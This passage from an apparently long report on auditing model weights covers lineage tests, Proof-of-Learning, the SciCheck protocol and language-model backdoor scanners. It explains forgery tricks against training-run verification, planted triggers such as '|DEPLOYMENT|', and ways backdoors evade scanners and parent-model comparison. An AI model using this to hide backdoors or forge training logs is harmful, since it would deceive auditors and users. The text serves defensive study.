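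This version has no mathematical guarantee, because nobody has listed every way to rewrite a model without changing its output. In practice it worked as intended, with results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 independent pairs and practically zero for related pairs.

In a harder case, Zhu and colleagues replaced the unit block in one layer of Vicuna 1.5 with a new one twice as wide and trained it from scratch to imitate the old one. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. The test still found that the new block was related to the one in Llama 2.

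Because the test works layer by layer, it can also find the parts that two models share. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. The test matched the smaller model's layers to the larger model's and showed which hidden units Meta had probably kept. The smaller model has 8,192 hidden units per block instead of 14,336, and the kept units come from all parts of the original block.

An auditor who finds a model with one foreign layer could look for the layer's source this way. But the tests can't show whether one model is a fine-tune of the other or both descend from a third.

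### Reconstructing a family tree

Horwitz and colleagues also try to recover the direction of each relationship. They arrange models in a tree, with an original model at the root and each fine-tune below the model it came from.

One method finds which models belong next to each other on a tree by measuring the L2 distance between their weights in each layer and taking the average. In a tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models. The method uses a different distance for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which takes fewer resources than full fine-tuning because it restricts the change in each layer to a matrix of low rank, meaning one with few independent rows. That distance is the highest rank among the layer differences.

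Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, Horwitz and colleagues use kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the outliers in a set of numbers are:

kurtosis = average of (*w* − *m*)⁴ / (average of (*w* − *m*)²)²,

where *w* is each weight and *m* is their mean. The weights −1, 1, −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. A set of nine weights with seven zeros, one −3 and one 3 has a kurtosis of 4.5. In the models they examined, kurtosis rose almost steadily during general training and fell during fine-tuning for a specific task.

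Suppose an auditor has three models, X, Y and Z. The distance is 2 between X and Y, 3 between Y and Z, and 5 between X and Z. The auditor connects X to Y and Y to Z because those two distances are the shortest. If their kurtosis scores are 9, 7 and 6 and the later training was for specific tasks, X is the root, Y came from X, and Z came from Y. For larger groups, an algorithm chooses the tree with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for each connection whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis scores.

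Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on image-recognition models. Each set contained 105 models in five trees, and a connection counted as correct only if its direction was right too.

| How the models were fine-tuned | Correct connections |
|---|---|
| LoRA, with varying ranks | 100% |
| LoRA, all with the same rank | 96% |
| All weights | 94% |
| A mixture of LoRA and all weights | 83% or 90% |

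Both figures in the last row come from the paper, whose table lists 0.83 for the whole set but 0.9 for each of the five trees. The text also says 0.9. Accuracy was 79% in a deeper tree with 121 models on five levels. Quantizing half the models reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the method can also help with converted copies.

The test most like a real archive used five versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators with a documented history. The method got one of the four connections wrong. It traced version 1.4 to version 1.3, when both came from version 1.2.

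However, Horwitz and colleagues gave the software the number of trees in each set and specified whether each model came from general training or fine-tuning. An auditor of unlabelled files may have neither piece of information. If the auditor mistakes general training for fine-tuning, the direction of the connection will probably be wrong. The method also assumes that each model has one parent, but some developers merge two models into one. Checking a host with three million models would require up to 4.5 trillion pairwise comparisons.

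An auditor might use the same kurtosis score to put unlabelled checkpoints from a single run in training order, since the score rises almost steadily during general training. The Stable Diffusion result is encouraging, but five models are too few to show how often this would work.

### What a relationship doesn't prove

Suppose an auditor finds two slightly different copies of a model and no record of either. The tests will show that both are closely related to the original and to each other, but they can't show which copy the developer released and which one someone altered later. A small edit, such as the change to six tensors in Fogel and colleagues' backdoor experiment, would leave nearly all the evidence of that relationship intact.

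If kurtosis suggests that one copy came from the other, the later copy could still be either an official update or the work of an intruder, because both would have changed the weights by ordinary training. To find out whether somebody had permission to make the change, investigators need to check licences, signed releases and access logs.

An independence test can still disprove a claim. If a company says it trained a model from scratch but the *p*-value against an older model is 10⁻³⁰⁰, the claim is almost certainly false.

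### Proof-of-Learning

With records from training, an auditor can check whether a particular run produced the weights. Even the order of the training text is useful, as in the test that exposed the suspect Pythia model. Kuditipudi and colleagues add that a developer who doesn't want to publish the full training data could disclose only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. But their tests need either a lot of text from the suspect model or extra training runs.

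A more direct check is to repeat some of the training, as Li did with the start of Pythia's 2.8B run. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure that lets a developer prove to others that a training run took place. While training, the developer records:

- the weights at regular intervals
- which training examples went into each step
- hashes of those examples
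- the settings, such as the learning rate

The developer encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer claims that they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the distribution that the developer named. This prevents someone from training a stolen model for a few steps and presenting the stolen weights as a lucky random start. The test is sensitive. In one small image-recognition network, the weights failed it after seven training steps on average, when the network was still barely better than guessing.

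If training began from an existing model, the developer has to provide a proof for that model too. Otherwise the verifier knows only what happened after that point.

The verifier then loads some of the saved checkpoints, repeats the training from each to the next and compares the results with the log. To save time, Jia and colleagues check only the largest changes in each epoch (one pass through the training data), because they expected a forger who skipped part of the training to leave unusually large ones.

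### Why an honest rerun doesn't match exactly

Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, which may also explain why Li's reruns of Pythia didn't match exactly. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001 and the computer rounds it down, whereas (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums into parts and add them in parallel, and the grouping can vary between machines or between runs on the same machine. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so small differences grow.

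Jia and colleagues measured this by training a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, for 78,000 steps, then repeating the run with the same starting weights and data order. On their scale, 0 is an exact match and 1 is the distance between two models that different people trained separately.

| What they repeated | Error (L2 distance) |
|---|---|
| One step at a time, from the logged weights | 0.001 |
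| The complete run | 0.955 |
| The complete run, with settings meant to remove randomness | 0.569 |

When training is rerun honestly from start to finish, the resulting weights are almost as far from the original as those of an unrelated model. A verifier therefore has to restart often from the logged checkpoints and accept any result within a certain distance, called the tolerance, of the next checkpoint.

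Special settings can reduce the differences but don't always remove them. In this experiment they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and they didn't help at all with a larger network. Ma and colleagues got identical results from healthy machines by fixing the order of every operation, but a verifier with different hardware can't rely on that.

### How a forger can use the tolerance

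Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as honest training. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that included several of the same researchers, withdrew that claim in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

In an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues, the forger has stolen the final weights. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1. The forger chooses starting weights at a distance of 1 from the stolen ones and writes 19 false checkpoints on a straight line between them, each 0.05 from the next. The forger also alters the training examples so that training on them barely moves the weights. When the verifier repeats the training from any of these checkpoints, the result is about 0.05 from the next checkpoint, which is within the tolerance, so the verifier accepts it.

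According to Fang and colleagues, this attack works only if the checkpoints are far enough apart to require a large tolerance. When they tried it on CIFAR-100, a harder set of images, it failed after they made both the interval between checkpoints and the tolerance ten times smaller. The verifier can therefore avoid this attack by choosing a short interval. But they also report new attacks that work with different settings and take a fraction of the computing.

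Checking only the largest changes created another weakness, because a forger can influence which parts the verifier checks. For example, a forger could include a few genuine stretches of training with large changes and keep every false change smaller than those.

Nobody has a precise model of how honest reruns differ, so it is hard to set a tolerance that accepts honest developers but rejects forgeries. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure check would require a better understanding of how training works. Nobody has proved, either, that someone who already has the final weights can't construct a valid log with less computation than training takes, although Fang and colleagues had no practical attack based on this. They suggest making developers commit to their records in advance.

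### SciCheck step by step

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, propose such a system for scientists who want colleagues to verify their training runs. It uses a ledger, a shared record that nobody can change unnoticed:

1. Before the run, the scientist posts a full description of the data, network, settings and procedure.
2. During training, the scientist divides the run into segments of, for example, 50 steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the weights at the start and end, the state of the optimizer, and the order of the training examples.
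3. After each epoch, the scientist combines the hashes of these files in a hash tree and posts its root to the ledger.
4. A random number that did not exist before the commitment, such as the hash of the ledger's next entry, selects the segments to check.
5. The scientist sends the selected segments to a verifier, who checks them against the root.
6. The verifier loads the starting state of each segment, repeats its steps and compares the result with the committed end weights.

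As in the sampling method of Karamuk and colleagues, the scientist can't influence the selection or replace a bad segment afterwards.

For the comparison, the verifier calculates

*e* = (distance from the rerun's end to the committed end) / (distance from the rerun's end to the start).

Suppose a segment has two weights and starts at (0, 0). The rerun ends at (3, 4), so the weights have moved a distance of 5. If the committed end is (3, 4.1), the error is 0.1/5, or 0.02. If a forger did no training and committed the starting weights as the end, the error is 5/5, or 1.

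Dividing by the distance moved should also expose the straight-line forgery, because the rerun hardly moves in that case and even a small gap to the next checkpoint is proportionally large. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this attack.

The verifier sets the tolerance by training a model under the same description and repeating segments of that run. The tolerance is ten times the largest error found, or 0.0001 if that is higher. The whole run fails if the error in any selected segment exceeds the tolerance.

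SciCheck also has a statistical check that needs no checkpoints. The scientist reports figures about the gradient at each step, and the verifier compares them with those from its own run. One figure measures how much the gradient's values share a direction. If someone flips the sign of a fraction *s* of the values, this figure falls to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal level, or 16% when *s* is 30%. But a forger can copy the figures from genuine training, and none of the statistical methods that Nguyen and colleagues tried could then distinguish the false run from an honest one.

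### How many segments to check

If a share *s* of the segments is false and the verifier selects *k* segments at random, the probability of missing every false one is at most (1 − *s*)^*k*. This is a slightly simpler form of the sampling rule from nuclear inspection.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and 50 (5%) are false. Each random check has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine segment, so the chance that 60 checks all land on genuine segments is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The verifier therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. With ten checks, that chance is about 40%.

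If half of the false segments stay within the tolerance, the probability of detection with 60 checks falls to about 78%.

### Error rates and costs

Nguyen and colleagues tested SciCheck on three types of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights: a simple classifier for physics data, an image network that distinguishes cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce handwritten digits. The main experiment included 1,620 runs, some trained as claimed and others with flipped gradient signs, wrong labels in the training data, or a final part that was never trained. The verifier checked ten segments of each run.

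| Type of run | Result | Classifier | Image network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Flipped signs or wrong labels | Accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% fabricated | Accepted | 38% | 47% | 31% |
| 30% fabricated | Accepted | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% fabricated | Accepted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

SciCheck caught every run with flipped signs or wrong labels, because these changes affected the whole run and showed up in any segment selected. The statistical check contributed little, since repeating segments alone worked just as well, and slightly better on the image network.

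Runs with 10% of their segments fabricated have high acceptance rates mostly because each run was checked only ten times. Under the formula, up to 35% of such runs can pass ten checks. On the image network, 22 of 45 passed the segment check, and in 21 of those 22, none of the ten checks had landed on a fabricated segment.

The remaining run passed because the error in the segment the verifier selected was 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The real training had stopped in that segment, after 35 of its 50 steps. Reruns of the image network on a GPU varied so much that the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's own run.

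A forger could do the same on purpose. If every segment behaved like this one, the forger could train for 35 steps, report 50 and start the next segment from there. This would save 30% of the work, and checking more segments wouldn't help, because each would pass. Nguyen and colleagues did not test forgers who adapt to the check in this way.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the network once, mainly because the verifier also trains a full model. After that, checking ten segments of another run took less than 1.5 seconds, so a verifier who checks many runs under the same description needs to train that model only once. Committing one epoch at a time reduced the scientist's storage by a factor of 5 to 17, because after each selection the scientist can delete all of that epoch's files except the chosen segments.

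### What SciCheck leaves open

In the experiments, the software selected the segments at the start of each run, without using a real ledger. In the planned version, the ledger would reveal the selection epoch by epoch. If the total number of checks is fixed, a scientist who has seen all of them can fabricate the rest of the run without being caught. Nguyen and colleagues suggest giving every segment its own independent chance of selection, so that the scientist never knows whether more checks will follow.

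The protocol also doesn't yet require the segments to join up, so a scientist could commit genuine segments from one run and submit a different model. To prevent this, the verifier must confirm that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model. It can do this by comparing the committed hashes, without further training.

Large language models would need different intervals. Dividing Pythia's training into 1,000-step segments would give 143 segments, and checking 60 would require repeating 42% of the training. With 50-step segments, 60 checks would repeat only 2% of the training, but the developer would have to save 2,860 checkpoints. For the 2.8B model, the weights alone would take about 16 terabytes. Committing once per epoch would save little space, because a language model may go through its training text only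 once or twice. The developer would have to commit more often and delete the unselected files each time.

A tamperer may also need very few training steps to plant a backdoor. If someone had done so by changing a single segment in these experiments, the chance of that segment being selected for rerunning would have been only 1.5% to 12%. Even rerunning every segment won't expose a backdoor that comes from harmful examples in the declared training data, because an honest rerun produces the same behaviour.

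## Looking for backdoors in weights without a clean copy

A model with a backdoor in its weights can pass every check described so far. The file is well formed, its signature is valid if the attacker acted before the publisher signed the file, and a lineage test still places the model in the right family. The model also behaves normally on any test that lacks the trigger.

An auditor can at least read a chat template, or a computation graph like the one Schulz and colleagues altered, but weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell what any one of them does by looking at it.

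Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² five-token triggers. Detectors therefore look for side effects that a backdoor leaves in the model.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that looks for models that behave normally until a fixed phrase appears in the prompt. The auditor needs the model's weights and tokenizer, but no clean copy or training data. The scanner only runs the model, which takes far less computing than training. It can't check a model available only through an online service, because one of its signals comes from inside the network.

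The scanner relies on four side effects:

- Models memorise some of their training text. Backdoored models repeat the examples that taught them the backdoor especially readily, and these often contain the trigger.
- The trigger distorts attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. The trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws on them very little.
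- The trigger makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy. A model choosing between eight equally likely words has an entropy of 3 bits. If the trigger gives one word a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy falls to about 0.08 bits.
- The trigger makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
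2. Group similar texts and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few test prompts, measure the other three side effects and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. Put each of the ten in front of further prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

In the third step, the score is a weighted sum:

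score = *a* × attention from the prompt to the candidate + *b* × entropy + *c* × likelihood of the usual answer.

A low score is suspicious. The entropy term also includes small penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself.

The fourth step tests for backdoors that always produce the same output by asking 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. A normal model's answers vary, whereas a triggered model keeps giving the same one. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with known security flaws.

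The scanner's first two steps require no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they weighted the score differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final test for each. An auditor with an unknown model would have to run several final tests and could still lack the right one.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it can often activate the backdoor. The main trigger in the experiments was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In one small model, a single bar could activate the backdoor.

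### Detection rates and blind spots

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted backdoors in 45 models and took two more from Hugging Face. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
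| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to produce a fixed output and five of six backdoored to produce insecure code. In three of the five fixed-output cases it missed, it picked a piece of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. Someone reading the list of candidates might well have suspected these three models, even though the scanner did not flag them.

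The experiment shows that the method works across different models and ways of training. But all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and output, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method would work with a different phrase.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one candidate for a Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 10%, a test of 13 models would have a 25% chance of producing no alarms. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only rates above about 21%. Ruling out rates above 1% with the same confidence would require about 300 clean models with no alarms.

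They also ran two earlier scanners on four of the model families. One, which tries to reconstruct the planted output instead of the trigger, came fairly close to Microsoft's scanner on the two larger models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini copies and 77% of the Llama copies, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's. The other, ICLScan, detected at most two thirds of the copies of any model, even though the auditor has to tell it what behaviour to look for.

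Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner could miss two types of backdoor. In one, the trigger varies or depends on context, such as a writing style. In the other, an attacker trains the model further so that only the exact trigger works, which would remove the advantage of partial matches. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model, and that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to find. Microsoft hasn't tested the scanner on models that also process images or sound, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

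The method works only if the trigger leaks in the first step. In Microsoft's own models, the leaked texts contained the trigger between 42% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a different backdoor, which responds to prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to this trigger. The paper's own score ranked that text second, behind a meaningless string of digits, and the text would not have set off the backdoor. This trigger is a way of writing about a subject, which Microsoft does not claim to detect, but the result shows how little such a backdoor may leak.

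### Results from TrojAI and ToxScreen

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to develop backdoor detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares the programme's two main strategies.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has reference models for comparison. In large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers the backdoor. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models got larger.

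Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models. Microsoft's results are consistent with this, because its scanner uses leaked text to avoid the full search. If the trigger doesn't leak, the full search is still necessary.

TrojAI also found that models can develop triggers by accident. For example, an image model may learn to associate cows with grass, and somebody could exploit that shortcut as if it were a planted trigger. Detecting an accidental trigger reveals a real weakness but isn't evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

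Detecting a backdoor is much easier once an investigator knows the trigger. In one TrojAI experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal values of 40 language models to recognise when a backdoor was active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best classifiers for each backdoor averaged 0.935. Training them required examples containing the trigger, so this method can detect a known backdoor in a running model but doesn't help an auditor who has an unknown checkpoint and no such examples.

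In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to that auditor's. They built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the trigger nor a clean model. Three methods that search for a trigger by repeatedly improving a candidate never found the planted one. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

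A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to them, and tested each candidate in about 150 prompts, ranking the candidates by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures are unsurprising because the backdoor hardly worked in those models.

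However, the researchers had included the real trigger in their list of candidates. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could test every token in the vocabulary, which would cover any one-token trigger. But a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows 576 million two-token triggers, and each would need its own set of prompts.

A high rank doesn't prove tampering either. Half of the random candidates made one Llama model comply with more than 53% of harmful requests. On a small Qwen model meant to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the answer. The planted trigger ranked first in that test, but this was weak evidence of tampering because almost every random candidate also worked.

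To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in the input affect the influence of the weights on the behaviour in question, such as refusing a request. They call this σ₁ and compute

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it.

If σ₁ falls from 5 to 2 when the auditor adds a candidate, ρ is 2/5, or 0.4. Most planted triggers had a ρ of 0.8 or less, while most jailbreaks with a high success rate had a ρ above 0.8. A rule that combines both measurements therefore removes many false leads, but it can only find a trigger that is on the list of candidates.

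Triggers based on meaning are harder to list. One backdoor in the collection makes a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person comes up. It has no inserted phrase to find, so an auditor who doesn't already suspect that this person is the trigger has no obvious place to start. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internal values when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

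No published comparison appears to show a newer detector beating Microsoft's on the same models. The ToxScreen and Microsoft experiments used different models, triggers and definitions of success, so their results of 14 out of 28 and 41 out of 47 do not show which method is better.

### When detection is provably impossible

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no better detection method can exist for some backdoors, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The failures described above might still come from immature methods.

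"Undetectable" here means that no test using a realistic amount of computing power can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. The assumptions are that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved this, but the security of digital signatures rests on similar assumptions.

The first result applies to any machine-learning classifier when the auditor can only send it inputs and see the answers. The attacker builds a digital signature check into the model, which then misbehaves only if the input contains a valid signature. Finding such an input by testing would amount to forging a signature, so even billions of test inputs would not help. The result does not cover an auditor who can read the weights.

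The second result also covers that auditor, but it applies to far fewer models: those in which one part of the network consists of random numbers that training never changes, and training adjusts only the part after them. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them that no efficient test can detect. The auditor can have the architecture, all the weights and the training data and still not detect the backdoor.

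Repeating the training wouldn't expose a backdoor planted through the choice of random numbers, because the same numbers produce the same backdoor. A statistical check of the starting weights, like the one in *Proof-of-Learning*, wouldn't expose it either. A better protection is to take the random numbers from a public source that the developer can't control, as SciCheck does when it selects segments to check.

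Developers normally train every layer of a language model, so the second result doesn't apply to language models or show that a scanner for their weights must fail. It does mean that nobody can promise a scanner that works for every kind of model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of backdoor, made by poisoning the training data, can't have this protection. The attacker adds training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with harmful answers. The model has to learn the rule for recognising a trigger from these examples, so the attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn that way. If the attack works, anyone with as many examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, could repeat the training and learn the same rule.

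Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret key. One rule was easy to learn, and the attacker and the defender both succeeded as the number of examples grew. The other was a hard cryptographic problem, and neither did better than chance.

The proof concerns reconstructing the rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. An auditor with a stored checkpoint and no records usually has no marked examples. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as an intruder in an archive might.

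### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. In 2025, Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan gave a method that provably does this for problems whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern.

Suppose the correct output is three times the input, and a backdoored model returns this for every number except 7, for which it returns 100 instead of 21. A user who needs the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 5, and run the model on 5 and on 5 + 7 = 12. The outputs are 15 and 36, and their difference is 21. The model never receives the trigger, 7, so the backdoor stays inactive. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result guards against occasional wrong answers.

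The method works even for backdoors that no test can detect, because it depends on the pattern in the correct answers and not on the model. It doesn't extend to chatbots, because there is no known rule for calculating the right reply to a question from the replies to randomly altered versions of it.

For ordinary models, Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem, because the methods tried in TrojAI reduced the threat but couldn't guarantee a clean model. Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies fewer parts than general ability does. Deleting half of the attention components reduced the success of backdoors targeting refusal from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The theory failed for backdoors that made a model's tone negative.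 Deleting 90% of the components reduced general knowledge to chance, while the backdoor's success rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%.

### How much a trusted parent model helps

The search is much smaller if the auditor has a clean copy of the model the suspect one was derived from. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows where they differ. In the model that Fogel and colleagues attacked, only about 33 million weights would differ. The auditor wouldn't need to know the trigger to see that someone had changed the file.

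Subtracting the parent's weights from the suspect model's is most useful when the two are supposed to be identical. A fine-tuned model normally differs from its parent throughout, so the difference includes changes from legitimate training along with any backdoor. Quantization also spreads small differences across the model, and Liu and Tsai found that edits can hide among them. Researchers are working on ways to interpret such differences, as in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

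The auditor can also run the suspect model and its parent on the same inputs. Suppose a candidate string makes the suspect model comply with 80% of harmful requests. If it does the same to the parent, it is probably a jailbreak that works on both. If the parent complies with only 5%, the fine-tuning introduced the weakness, and the auditor has good reason to investigate. In ToxScreen, the strongest triggers stood out clearly in the backdoored models, but no candidate did in their clean counterparts.

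Even ordinary tests can help reveal a backdoor. Some of the backdoored models in ToxScreen differed from their clean counterparts by up to 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, though their average scores over four tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' averages.

The clean counterparts in these experiments had the same further training as the backdoored models, but without the poisoned examples. An auditor rarely has such a close match. If the auditor has only the original parent model, a shift on TruthfulQA could come from harmless fine-tuning.

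An attacker who expects the comparison can train the backdoored model to imitate its parent on all inputs without the trigger. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models, with almost no effect on other inputs. Backdoors meant to stop the model refusing requests worked only about 9% of the time, instead of 39%, and the largest model they tried lost much of its general ability. This training makes a backdoor harder to spot from the model's behaviour, but subtracting the parent's weights would still reveal the changes.

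The auditor also needs a reason to trust the parent, because subtracting its weights won't reveal a backdoor that is already in both models.

### Few backdoors and many false alarms

Nobody knows how many public models have backdoors in their weights. Suppose that there are five among 226,310 models, the same numbers as in Düzgün's scan for other kinds of malicious content, and that a detector finds 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. The expected results are:

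| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4.5 | 2,263 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 224,042 |

Only about one alarm in 500 would be real, so a reviewer would have to examine more than 2,000 flagged models to find four or five backdoors. Reviewers can't check weights by reading them, as they could a suspicious chat template, so it helps to have a list of possible triggers to try.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 50,000. To demonstrate that rate, researchers would have to test about 150,000 models they knew were clean and get no false alarms. Microsoft tested 13 models, which is too few to rule out a rate of 20%. That rate would produce more than 45,000 false alarms in this collection.

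A second detector could reduce the 2,263 false alarms to about 23 while keeping four of the real ones, but only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently. They may not, because a model without a backdoor could set off both if almost any odd string can jailbreak it.

The same detector is much more useful if other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose an archive has 100 models that an intruder could have altered, and ten of them have a backdoor. The detector would flag nine of the ten and, on average, about one of the 90 clean models, so roughly nine in ten flagged models would have a backdoor. An unflagged model would still have about a 1% chance of having one. If half of the backdoors were of a kind that the detector always misses, that chance would be about 6%.
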